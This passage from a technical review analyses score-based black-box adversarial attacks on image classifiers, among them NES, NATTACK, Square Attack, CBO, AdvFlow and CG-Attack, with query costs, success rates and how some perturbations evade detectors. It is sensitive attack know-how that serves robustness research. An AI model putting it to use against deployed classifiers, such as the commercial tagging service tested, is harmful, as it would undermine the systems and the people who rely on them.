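Only the first entry is useful. Its expected value is 1, so the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is approximately

$$\cos^2 \approx \frac{b}{b+d+1}$$

The estimate points in the same direction as the gradient when their cosine is 1, and at right angles to it when the cosine is 0. The table gives the cosine for a CIFAR-10 image and a 299 × 299 photograph.

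| Random directions | 3,072 colour values | 268,203 colour values |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 30,000 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The first row corresponds to one round of the NES attack, whose 50 queries form 25 opposite pairs. The second row is close to one round of NATTACK. The number of directions needed to reach a given cosine is proportional to the number of colour values. A cosine of 0.5 takes about 1,000 directions for the small image and 89,000 for the large one.

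Attacks work with much poorer estimates than that, partly because information builds up over rounds. If the loss is linear, 43 rounds of 300 samples give as good an estimate as one round of 12,900, with a cosine of 0.90 on CIFAR-10. An attack may also succeed much earlier. A change that fills the usual CIFAR-10 ball has a Euclidean length of about 1.7. At a cosine of 0.30, it lowers a linear loss as much as a change of length 0.5 directly down the gradient, which may be enough to cross the boundary of an undefended network.

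For a given $\ell_\infty$ bound, the largest allowed change to the larger photograph is also about nine times as long, in Euclidean distance, as the largest allowed change to a CIFAR-10 image. If the decision boundary were equally far from both images, this extra length would cancel the lower cosine.

Measured query counts lie between these extremes. With a bound of 0.05 and a chosen target label, the NES attack needed a median of 1,786 queries on CIFAR-10 in the test by Roith and colleagues and 11,550 on ImageNet in the original paper. The ImageNet images had 87 times as many colour values and took 6.5 times as many queries. The networks and the number of classes also differed, so this comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of image size.

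### Searching for a small pattern and enlarging it

On ImageNet, NATTACK reduces the dimension to 3,072 by searching over a 32 × 32 color image and enlarging it. A gradient estimate from 300 samples again has a cosine of 0.30, but only with the part of the gradient that enlarged patterns can follow. If that part has length $r$ and the whole gradient has length 1, the estimate's cosine with the whole gradient is $0.30\,r$.

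Fewer dimensions do not help by themselves. A randomly chosen space of 3,072 dimensions would contain a part of length

$$r \approx \sqrt{3072/268203} \approx 0.107$$

The overall cosine would then be 0.032, slightly worse than the 0.033 from searching the full image. Enlargement saves queries only if the network is unusually sensitive to smooth, large-scale changes. If $r$ were 0.5, the cosine would be 0.15, and matching that in the full space would take about 6,100 directions.

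Several attacks rely on this sensitivity. Li and colleagues started ZOO at 32 × 32 on ImageNet because it was extremely slow at full resolution. They moved to 64 × 64 after 2,000 iterations and to 128 × 128 after 10,000. Roith and colleagues include "pixel tiling", which gives every pixel in a block the same change, in their low-resolution tests. SimBA-DCT uses low-frequency waves for the same reason.

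### Scores, one score or only labels

The amount of information in each reply affects the cost even more than the size of the image. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with randomly chosen target labels and a bound of 0.05, under three kinds of access:

| What the attacker sees | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
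| The top label and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Only the top label | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

If the reply contains every class's probability, the attacker can start from the original photograph and track the target class's probability as it rises. The budget in this setting was a million queries per image. If the reply contains only the top class, the target's probability is usually missing, so the attack starts from a picture of the target class and gradually moves it toward the original photograph while keeping the target label in the reply. This took about four times as many queries.

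An attacker who sees only the label can't tell from it whether the attack is making progress, even with that picture. Ilyas and colleagues measured progress by submitting randomly altered copies of the image and counting how often the model still returned the target label. Each value then takes a batch of queries instead of one, and the median number of queries rose to 234 times that of the attack with full scores. Label-only attacks have since come to need far fewer queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) puts the number in the thousands, compared with dozens for the strongest score-based attacks.

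### NATTACK with 10,000 queries

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested NATTACK with a limit of 10,000 queries per image, down from the original 180,000, and reduced the samples per round from 300 to 20. They attacked Wide ResNet-32 networks for CIFAR-10, one undefended and three with different forms of adversarial training, using a perturbation bound of 8/255. They compared NATTACK with SimBA, Bandits and their own attack, AdvFlow.

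| Network | Bandits | NATTACK | SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Success rate** | | | |
| Undefended | 98.8% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Free adversarial training | 37.1% | 39.0% | 35.5% |
| Fast adversarial training | 36.6% | 36.9% | 35.1% |
| Adversarial training with rotations | 37.7% | 38.0% | 35.6% |
| **Mean queries (median)** | | | |
| Undefended | 553 (182) | 238 (200) | 238 (126) |
| Free adversarial training | 1,063 (354) | 875 (400) | 463 (244) |
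| Fast adversarial training | 1,066 (358) | 973 (400) | 429 (234) |
| Adversarial training with rotations | 1,085 (408) | 942 (400) | 472 (259) |

On the undefended network, NATTACK succeeded on every image with an average of 238 queries, fewer than a single round would use at the original setting of 300 samples. That average is probably too high, because success was checked only every 200 queries, which made 200 the lowest possible count. A mean of 238 implies that the attack had already succeeded on at least 81% of the averaged images by the first check. This difference in counting may partly explain SimBA's lower median.

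The query counts for adversarially trained networks understate how many queries the attacks needed, because they cover only images that all four attacks solved, at most 36% of the total. Under free adversarial training, NATTACK failed on 61% of images and used 10,000 queries on each. If its other successes took no more than the 875 queries in the table, the average over all images would be about 6,400, or 16,500 for each adversarial example found. SimBA, which was designed for Euclidean bounds, may have stopped before using its whole budget, which could explain part of its apparent speed.

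NATTACK used slightly fewer queries on average than Bandits on these networks, but on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Bandits used fewer on all three adversarially trained networks. On one of them, Bandits also succeeded on more images, 40.4% compared with 35.4% for NATTACK.

Li and colleagues compared NATTACK with the NES attack by plotting the average number of queries per successful image at different success rates. Against six defences, NATTACK needed fewer queries at most success rates, and the gap widened as the required rate rose. Against stochastic activation pruning, it needed fewer only above 80%, so a small query budget would favour the NES attack.

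### Ways of saving queries

Roith and colleagues collected results for untargeted attacks on ImageNet with a bound of 0.05. These are the figures for Inception-v3, with means over successful attacks:

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 1.1% | 16,800 | – |
| NES attack | 1.6% | 1,388 | 1,072 |
| Bandits | 4.6% | 1,117 | – |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
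| CBO | 1.5% | 417 | 120 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |

They ran only the NES attack and CBO themselves and copied the other rows. The stated budget was 10,000 queries, but ZOO's mean is higher, so it must come from a test with a larger limit. The large differences are probably real, but the order of SignHunter and CBO could change if both were tested under the same conditions.

**Carrying information between steps.** The NES attack discards its last gradient estimate, apart from some momentum, and starts each new one from random noise. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry noticed that gradients are similar across successive steps of PGD and across neighbouring pixels. Their Bandits attack keeps a running estimate of the gradient and uses new queries to correct it. A good estimate can replace many random directions, but a misleading one takes queries to correct.

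SimBA is a random search that picks one direction from a fixed set and tries a step along it. If that doesn't lower the probability of the correct class, it tries the opposite step, and it keeps whichever helps. Each attempt takes one or two queries, and the attack doesn't need an accurate gradient.

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, starts by adding vertical stripes to the image. It then tries coloured squares at random positions, one query at a time, and keeps those that reduce the loss. Convolutional networks are especially sensitive to such shapes. Against VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the attack needed a median of one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images.

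Roith and colleagues tested whether other attacks could use the squares. They fixed the number and colours of the squares and let each attack adjust their sizes and positions. The NES attack failed on 29.6% of images and CBO on 20.9%. When CBO instead added new random squares at every step, its failure rate fell to 1.2% and its average query count to 227. The gain therefore comes largely from trying new squares, and smoothly adjusting existing ones cannot reproduce it.

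*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) used Square Attack and SimBA to make a classifier label cats as dogs. Square Attack needed fewer queries but failed on 13 of 150 images, perhaps partly because its limit was 10,000 iterations and SimBA's was 100,000. Its images were also easier to detect. A detector that looked for unusual frequencies scored 0.96 at separating them from normal images, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.63 on SimBA's images.

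**Better starting points.** NATTACK's regression network saves queries on each new image once the attacker has paid to collect its training pairs.

An attacker with a similar network, called a surrogate, can use its gradient as a first guess for the target's. Even a poor guess can be useful. By the cosine formula, a surrogate gradient with a cosine of only 0.1 to the target's gradient is as accurate as an estimate from about 2,700 random directions on a 299 × 299 image, but only 31 on CIFAR-10.

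Zheng and colleagues found that attacks combining a surrogate with queries performed best among the score-based attacks they tested. *TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark, tested whether querying the target to refine images from a group of surrogates improves attacks. Across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the queries brought little or no benefit, and existing attacks did poorly in the harder settings.

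These results do not contradict each other, because BlackboxBench compares surrogate-assisted attacks with attacks that use only queries. But the results suggest that surrogates may account for most of the performance of the attacks that use them. Those attacks also follow a network's gradients, so they are less useful for testing whether an attack can succeed without gradients.

### Consensus-based optimization

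CBO keeps a group of trial changes $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and computes a weighted average, the consensus point:

$$c = \frac{\sum_n x_n\,e^{-\alpha f(x_n)}}{\sum_n e^{-\alpha f(x_n)}}$$

Trials with a low loss $f$ get more weight, and a larger $\alpha$ strengthens this preference. Each trial then moves toward $c$ and receives random noise proportional to its distance from $c$. The search is therefore wide while the trials are far apart and becomes finer as they gather, whereas the NES attack samples at a fixed width.

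Roith and colleagues connect the two methods through a variant called consensus hopping, in which every trial jumps straight to the consensus point and gets fresh noise of a fixed width. They prove that, for smooth losses and unlimited samples, consensus hopping and the NES update both approximate ordinary gradient steps. The two performed almost identically in their experiments, averaging 1,833 and 1,823 queries in a targeted test on CIFAR-10.

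Full CBO behaves differently, and whether it saves queries depends on the task:

| Task | Network | NES attack: mean (median) | CBO: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 1,823 (1,786) | 494 (310) |
| Untargeted, ImageNet | VGG-16 | 729 (154) | 140 (10) |
| Untargeted, ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 1,388 (1,072) | 417 (120) |
| Targeted, ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 10,164 (7,651) | 14,478 (7,800) |

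Some of CBO's advantage on easy images comes from its initial random trials. Its median of 10 queries on VGG-16 equals one batch of trials, so for at least half the images, random changes fooled the model before the group had moved. The NES attack starts at the unaltered photograph, samples very close to it, and uses 51 queries per round, including one to check for success, so it cannot finish that quickly even when almost any large change would work.

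On targeted ImageNet attacks, CBO was slower on average than the NES attack and failed on 3.5% of images, compared with 1.7% for NES. Roith and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to suggest a cause. In it, the only adversarial points lay in a small region at the edge of the ball. CBO pulls its group of points toward their weighted average, which draws them inward, away from that edge, whereas the NES attack can follow the slope to it. They don't regard this as a full explanation.

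CBO also did well on an adversarially trained MNIST network when allowed a million queries per image over five runs. It reduced accuracy to 88.53%, compared with 89.62% for standard PGD and 88.25% for Square Attack. A comparison at that budget tests whether a long search can find errors that a standard gradient attack misses, rather than how efficient the search is.

### BlackboxBench and recent comparisons

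BlackboxBench runs its attacks in a shared code base, so differences in programming and stopping rules matter less. It tests query attacks on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 1,000 ImageNet images. Among score-based attacks, Zheng and colleagues rank MCG first overall, with PRGF close behind; both use surrogate models. Square Attack is the best random search, and SignHunter is the best method that estimates gradients from queries alone. NES, an early baseline, also estimates gradients this way.

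NATTACK is missing from the ranking in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark built by the Secure Computing Lab of Big Data in Shenzhen. It is also missing from the 16 score-based attacks listed on the benchmark's website, which include the NES attack, Bandits, SimBA, Square Attack and AdvFlow. Roith and colleagues cite NATTACK as a variant of the NES attack but do not test it.

The number of queries also depends on the target network and the image. Zheng and colleagues divided the average number of queries by the success rate, so a network scores as harder to attack if attacks on it need more queries or fail more often. By this measure, two newer designs, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, were harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Older query counts on ResNet-50 or VGG may therefore understate how many queries an attack on a newer network would need. For some images, every attack failed or needed very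 many queries. Plots of the surrounding decision boundaries suggested that these images lie far from any boundary, while easy images lie near several.

Two papers from late 2026 show current uses of these methods. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses the NES attack and Square Attack as interchangeable search methods inside an image generator, with at most 60 or 120 queries at each active step. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) compares a new attack with AdvFlow and several other attacks that use generative models. The new attack had the highest success rate on all eight target networks and the lowest average query count on seven, but the averages again include only successful attacks.

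## Richer distributions and guaranteed success rates

NATTACK's Gaussian adds independent noise to every coordinate. On CIFAR-10, the tanh step and the clipping also treat each colour value separately, so the random change to one pixel is unrelated to the random change to its neighbour. In photographs, however, neighbouring pixels tend to brighten and darken together. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix could represent this dependence, but for 3,072 colour values the matrix has about 4.7 million separate entries, far too many to estimate from a few thousand queries. Some later attacks get the dependence from a neural network trained in advance and use their queries to adjust the network's Gaussian input noise.

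### AdvFlow

AdvFlow, by Dolatabadi and colleagues, replaces NATTACK's tanh step with a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns Gaussian noise into images and can also run exactly backwards. They trained the flow on clean images, adjusting its weights to make those images as probable as possible. If the flow $f$ turns the noise vector $z$ into the image $x$, the log-probability density of the image is

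$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

where $p_Z$ is the Gaussian density. The second term accounts for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around $z$.

Each layer of the flow splits its input into two halves, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_1 &= z_1 \odot \exp(s_1(z_2)) + t_1(z_2)\\
x_2 &= z_2 \odot \exp(s_2(x_1)) + t_2(x_1)
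\end{aligned}
$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and the functions $s$ and $t$ are ordinary neural networks. To reverse a layer, one computes $s_2(x_1)$ and $t_2(x_1)$, solves the second line for $z_2$, and then solves the first for $z_1$. The networks $s$ and $t$ themselves never have to run backwards.

The attack first runs the flow backwards on the original image to find its noise vector, which becomes the starting mean. It then draws Gaussian samples around the mean, runs the flow forwards to turn them into images, clips these into the perturbation ball and submits them to the classifier. It uses the returned scores to update the mean as NATTACK does, while the flow stays fixed. An attacker needs images similar to the classifier's training data but no surrogate classifier, and can reuse the flow against any classifier for that kind of image.

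Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a short lemma about the resulting perturbations. For a small change $\delta_z$ to the noise vector, the change to the image is approximately

$$\delta \approx J\,\delta_z$$

where $J$ is the matrix of slopes of the flow at that point. With NATTACK's tanh step, this matrix is diagonal, so each noise coordinate moves one colour value. A trained flow has entries off the diagonal, so one noise coordinate moves many colour values together.

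For example, suppose two noise coordinates $a$ and $b$ change the first colour value by $a$ and the second by $0.8a + 0.6b$. Each value varies as much as it would with independent noise, but the two move in the same direction in about 80% of draws instead of 50%.

NATTACK cannot match AdvFlow's distributions, but it can generate the same individual perturbations, although Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that it cannot. NATTACK's mean can take any pattern, including a smooth one. Only the random variation around the mean has to be independent between pixels, except on ImageNet, where NATTACK enlarges a small picture and so gives neighbouring pixels similar noise. This dependence between pixels is the same for every photograph, whereas a flow's varies with the image.

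In the same 10,000-query test as before, the two attacks had these success rates:

| Network | CIFAR-10: NATTACK | CIFAR-10: AdvFlow | SVHN: NATTACK | SVHN: AdvFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 90.3% |
| Free adversarial training | 39.0% | 41.2% | 50.3% | 50.8% |
| Fast adversarial training | 36.9% | 40.2% | 35.4% | 41.5% |
| Adversarial training with rotations | 38.0% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 44.2% |

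AdvFlow did slightly better than NATTACK on every adversarially trained network and worse on the undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, it needed less than half as many queries as NATTACK on the adversarially trained networks, but four times as many on the undefended one. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that AdvFlow attacks higher-level features, which adversarially trained networks rely on more. Undefended networks are vulnerable to fine, unstructured noise, which is harder to produce with a flow trained on photographs.

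### Detectability

The larger difference is in how easily detectors recognise the images. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested three detectors that examine a classifier's internal activations. The Mahalanobis detector, for example, fits a Gaussian to each class's activations and measures how far a new image's activations lie from the nearest Gaussian. They trained each detector on 10% of the clean, noisy and adversarial images and tested it on the rest. The table gives the area under the ROC curve in per cent, which is the chance that a detector gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one. A detector that guessed would score 50.

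| Dataset | Detector | NATTACK | AdvFlow, untrained flow | AdvFlow, trained flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Local intrinsic dimensionality | 78.7 | 84.4 | 57.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 98.0 | 99.5 | 66.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Residual flow | 97.9 | 99.4 | 67.0 |
| SVHN | Local intrinsic dimensionality | 57.7 | 58.9 | 61.1 |
| SVHN | Mahalanobis | 73.2 | 74.7 | 64.7 |
| SVHN | Residual flow | 69.7 | 74.9 | 64.7 |

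On CIFAR-10, two detectors recognised NATTACK's images almost perfectly but AdvFlow's only moderately well. The gap was much smaller on SVHN, where one detector recognised AdvFlow's images slightly better than NATTACK's.

The untrained flow has random weights, so its perturbations also have dependent components, but they were easier to detect than NATTACK's in all six tests. Dependence alone therefore does not make perturbations hard to detect; the flow must also learn the kind of dependence found in real photographs. These detectors assume that adversarial images come from a visibly different distribution than clean ones, and AdvFlow is a counterexample.

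### CG-Attack

AdvFlow's flow learns what images look like, but not which changes fool classifiers. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a flow on adversarial perturbations. Its attack, CG-Attack, uses a conditional flow, which takes Gaussian noise and an image and returns a perturbation for that image.

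Collecting enough adversarial perturbations to train such a model would be slow. Instead, they gave every perturbation $\eta$ in the ball a target probability based on its loss on surrogate classifiers:

$$P(\eta \mid x) \propto \exp(-\lambda L(\eta, x))$$

where $L$ is the margin loss and $\lambda$ sets how strongly a high loss counts against a perturbation. They then trained the flow to match these probabilities, which requires the surrogates' gradients. Against the target, the attack uses only returned scores.

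A flow learned on surrogates may fit the target badly, since the target can have a different architecture, training images and classes. Relearning the whole flow would take too many queries because it has so many parameters. Feng and colleagues therefore transfer the network that turns Gaussian noise into perturbations, but relearn the mean and spread of the noise for each image. They assume that the network would be similar for different classifiers, so that adjusting the noise can account for most of the difference.

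The attack adjusts the Gaussian with covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES), an evolution strategy that favours the best samples in each batch and learns the Gaussian's shape as well as its mean. The attack also searches only low-frequency patterns, which reduces the number of dimensions.

The table compares success rates with a limit of 10,000 queries, or 500 for Imagga, a commercial image-tagging service. SignHunter uses no surrogates.

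| Target | NATTACK | AdvFlow | SignHunter | CG-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four undefended CIFAR-10 networks | 99.6–100% | 97.2–100% | 93.3–100% | 99.9–100% |
| Four undefended ImageNet networks | 90.9–95.6% | 95.5–99.3% | 100% | 97.3–100% |
| Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network | 26.1% | 36.8% | 58.1% | 58.5% |
| Adversarially trained ImageNet network | 29.7% | 32.7% | 60.1% | 63.3% |
| Imagga | 50% | 35% | 50% | 85% |

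CG-Attack averaged only 30 to 82 queries on the undefended CIFAR-10 networks, with a median of one. The first sample therefore fooled the target on at least half of the images before CMA-ES had adjusted anything, so all of the useful information for those images came from the surrogates.

CG-Attack beat SignHunter by only 0.4 and 3.2 percentage points against the adversarially trained networks, so a high success rate did not require a richer distribution. When the surrogates were also adversarially trained, CG-Attack's success rate rose to 64.3% on CIFAR-10 and 72.1% on ImageNet. The Imagga test used only 20 images. CG-Attack fooled the service on 17 of them, and SimBA, the next best attack, on 14.

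Feng and colleagues also trained the surrogates on different CIFAR-10 classes from the target. The average success rate fell from nearly 100% to 98.7%, and the average number of queries more than doubled, from 53 to 121. Adapting the Gaussian seems to have compensated for most of the mismatch, though it took more queries. The evidence for partial transfer is indirect, because NATTACK's success rate hardly fell in this test either. Comparing the same flow with and without the adaptation would measure the benefit directly.

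### Searching inside a diffusion model

The most recent attack of this kind, *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, searches inside a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image over many small denoising steps. It starts from a definition of the adversarial distribution as a product:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto p_{\text{victim}}(x)\; p_{\text{distance}}(x)$$

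The first factor is large where the classifier gives a wrong label, and the second is large near the original image. A diffusion model that reconstructs the original replaces the distance factor. The attack runs the original partway back toward noise and then denoises it, using queries to nudge each intermediate state toward misclassification. Unlike NATTACK, it produces one image per run and doesn't learn a distribution that the attacker can sample from afterwards.

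With at most 720 queries per image, the best version without extra guidance reduced average accuracy on eleven undefended ImageNet classifiers from 89.4% to 12.1%. Methods that change every coordinate at once worked best. NES and a close relative reduced accuracy to 12–13%, compared with 24.1% for Square Attack and 70.8% for SimBA. Square Attack lost the advantage it has on ordinary pixels when applied to the diffusion model's internal representation.

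The diffusion attack reduced accuracy to 9.6% on four adversarially trained networks. This result is not comparable with AdvFlow's success rate of about 40%, because the diffusion attack sets no limit on the final change to the pixels. A version that also steers the image toward the classifier's second choice reduced accuracy further, but it can add visible features of that class, which makes it less clear that the new label is a mistake.

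### Guaranteeing a minimum success rate

None of these attacks says how often a fresh sample from its final distribution would fool the classifier. For NATTACK, a low average loss does not settle the matter. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, made the success rate itself the goal. For an image with correct label $y$, they look for a distribution $\varphi$ such that

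$$\Pr_{x' \sim \varphi}\,[f(x') \neq y] \ge p$$

where $f$ is the classifier's predicted label and $p$ is a success rate chosen in advance. They call $\varphi$ an adversarial distribution. In most of their experiments, it is a Gaussian around a shifted copy of the image. Checking the condition requires only predicted labels, so the attack works without class scores.

No one can compute this probability exactly for a black-box model, but one can bound it by counting. Suppose the attacker draws $n$ independent samples and the classifier mislabels $k$ of them. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the success rate $\underline{p}$ at which a count of $k$ or more would have probability only $\alpha$:

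$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,\underline{p}^{\,j}(1-\underline{p})^{n-j} = \alpha$$

The true rate is then at least $\underline{p}$ with confidence $1-\alpha$. If the classifier mislabels every sample, only the last term remains, and the equation becomes $\underline{p}^{\,n} = \alpha$. For 1,000 errors in 1,000 samples and 99.9% confidence,

$$\underline{p} = 0.001^{1/1000} \approx 0.993$$

Other counts give these bounds at the same confidence:

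| Samples | Mislabelled | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 0.976 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.451 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.871 |
| 50 | 14 | 0.113 |

The bottom rows matter because Hong and colleagues used 50 samples and $p = 10\%$ by default. At 99.9% confidence, a distribution would pass that test if the model misclassified 14 of the 50 samples. A "certifiable" attack may therefore guarantee a success rate of only 10%.

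The first distribution that passes the test is often far from the original image. To bring it closer, Hong and colleagues use a theorem from randomized smoothing, a defence that certifies a classifier's label by averaging over noise. If a Gaussian of width $\sigma$ has a success rate of at least $\underline{p}$, the attacker can shift it by any $\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \sigma\bigl[\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}) - \Phi^{-1}(p)\bigr]$$

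and the rate will still be at least $p$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The worst case is a flat decision boundary directly across the path of the shift, and the formula gives the distance at which the success rate would then fall to $p$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $\underline{p} = 0.993$ and $p = 0.9$, the attacker can shift the distribution by about 0.29 without a new query. The attack alternates between shifting and counting until it has no room left to move.

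### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the success rate across many draws from one distribution, for one image and one classifier, so any particular sample can still fail. If the owner retrains the classifier or adds a defence, the attacker has to measure the success rate again. If a defence makes random choices, the measured rate accounts for them, provided the defence keeps making them in the same way. This test is stricter than the one behind NATTACK's published success rates, because an image that a defence mislabels only 1% of the time would not meet even the 10% threshold.

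*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that a finite number of samples can support a claim about a misclassification rate with a stated level of confidence, but cannot verify it. That confidence falls if the attacker tests many distributions and keeps the first that passes. With 15 tests at 99.9% confidence each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 1.5%. Drawing fresh samples from the final distribution avoids this problem.

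The main cost is the size of the perturbation. The definition requires valid colour values but sets no limit on the distance from the original. Hong and colleagues measured these averages on CIFAR-10 with $p = 90\%$:

| Noise width $\sigma$ | Euclidean distance from original to sample | Distance from original to mean | Images with a certified distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.39 | 3.96 | 94.2% |
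| 0.25 | 12.95 | 2.34 | 91.2% |
| 0.50 | 19.41 | 0.43 | 90.0% |

The usual bound of 8/255 allows changes of length up to about 1.7, so even the narrowest noise in the table produces changes more than four times as long as the bound allows. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the mean hardly moves, and the distribution is roughly the original image with very heavy noise added. The classifier's errors at that setting are weak evidence of how it handles small perturbations.

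Most of this size comes from the noise. At $\sigma = 0.25$, raising the required success rate from 50% to 95% increased the average distance only from 12.65 to 13.09. On a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, the attack reduced accuracy from 80.9% to 9.8% using changes with an average length of 6.31. This is consistent with the much lower success rates of NATTACK and AdvFlow on adversarially trained networks, because those attacks had to stay inside a far smaller ball.

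However, a guaranteed success rate doesn't require large perturbations. The counting bound works for any distribution, including NATTACK's, which clips every sample into the ball. After the search, an attacker could draw 1,000 new samples from the final Gaussian and compute the same lower bound. The shifting theorem would not apply to the clipped images in this form. The success rate might also be low for many images, but any rate certified this way would hold within the usual limits.

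### What a distribution adds to a single adversarial example

A distribution with a high success rate can supply any number of adversarial examples without further queries, but those examples may not differ much from one another. If NATTACK's mean lies far outside the ball, clipping makes nearly all of the samples almost identical. A 99% success rate is then evidence about only a small region, whereas the same rate for widely differing samples shows that the vulnerable region is broad.

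Neither figure is the share of the ball that is adversarial, because the attack looks for places where the classifier fails. Estimating that share requires uniform samples from the whole ball. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, compared uniform noise with a learned distribution, a mixture of Gaussians whose shape depends on the image and its label. They trained it with the classifier's gradients to cause as many errors as possible. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 16/255, they found:

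| Perturbations | Share still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% |
| Learned mixture | 76.3% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 3.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks | 0% |

Every image had an adversarial example within the ball, but random noise rarely produced one. The learned mixture produced many more, though three-quarters of its samples were still classified correctly.

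Wang and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the lowest share of correctly classified samples that any allowed distribution can produce. They prove that this measure lies between worst-case robustness and robustness to a fixed kind of noise. Its value depends on which distributions are allowed. Without restrictions, a distribution can put all its probability on a single adversarial example, and the measure becomes identical to worst-case robustness.

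Their estimates are also higher than the minimum they are meant to find. According to their proof, letting the distribution depend on the image cannot raise the minimum. Yet with seven Gaussians, the share rose from 73.3% for a distribution that ignored the image to 84.2% for one that used it. The training evidently missed more damaging distributions, so the estimates are upper limits on the true minimum. NATTACK's search has the same limitation.

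The other use Li and colleagues suggested is adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for training on a distribution rather than the worst case, because ordinary adversarial training can overcompensate for a few rare perturbations. It proposes making most perturbations harmless.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, tried training on samples from the product distribution described above. They drew the samples with Langevin dynamics, which alternates gradient steps with random noise, so their method is not gradient-free. It also gives slightly less weight to samples with a high loss. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

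| Training examples | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | Robustness to random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.0% | 45.8% | 77.0% |
| Samples, equal weights | 83.0% | 32.2% | 79.8% |
| Samples, reduced weight for high loss | 82.4% | 32.5% | 80.6% |

The last column shows results for the largest random perturbations tested. Training on samples gained about three points against these perturbations but lost more than 13 under PGD. That trade-off may suit a camera with a noisy sensor, but it is a poor one when an attacker searches for the worst case.

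The loss of worst-case robustness, seen in the lower PGD accuracy, must come mainly from the samples themselves. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the reduced weights, which they say stop the network from concentrating on extreme examples, but in their own comparison accuracy under PGD was just as low with equal weights. The reduction is also very small, since they multiply each sample's weight by $\exp(-0.001 \times \text{loss})$, and a sample with a loss of 10 still counts 99% as much as one with a loss of zero.

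NATTACK would also need much more computation than PGD for this purpose. Ten steps of PGD take ten forward and ten backward passes through the network, while NATTACK needed an average of 238 forward passes per image even against an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The classifier changes throughout training, so a distribution learned early on soon becomes outdated. A conditional flow like CG-Attack's would need less computation per image, because it can produce a perturbation for a new image in one pass, but it would need regular retraining as the classifier improved.

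## What it shows when a gradient-free attack succeeds and a gradient attack fails

Suppose PGD leaves a defended model 60% accurate and a gradient-free attack leaves it 20% accurate. Many researchers would conclude that the defence masks its gradients. *Keep It Real* reasons this way about a compression defence that withstands attacks through its own gradients but fails against black-box attacks and BPDA. *Fluently Lying* (2026) applies the same test to an object detector and gets the opposite result. Transferred images had almost no effect on the detector while white-box attacks had a large effect, which the paper cites as evidence against masking.

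Part of this reasoning is close to a proof, and part is a guess about causes. Written out, it has four steps:

1. Every adversarial example that an attack finds inside the perturbation ball is real. The share of images that an attack flips is therefore a lower bound on the share that some attack could flip.
2. A white-box attacker can do whatever a black-box attacker can, because knowing the weights doesn't stop anyone from sending queries.
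3. So if a black-box attack finds adversarial examples that the white-box evaluation missed, the white-box evaluation underperformed, and the robust accuracy it reported is too high.
4. The likely cause is that the model masks its gradients.

The first three steps hold if both attacks use the same model, images and ball, and if the model always gives the same output for the same image. But step 2 is about what a white-box attacker can do, and PGD is only one option, so a particular run of PGD isn't guaranteed to beat a gradient-free search.

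The two attacks may also have used very different amounts of computation. NATTACK's full budget of 180,000 queries is equivalent to 9,000 runs of ten-step PGD, counting each backward pass as one query. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence does not become more robust by making attacks slower, so NATTACK's success still counts against the defence even if it took more computation. But the difference is a reason to give PGD more steps and more starting points before concluding that it failed because of the gradients.

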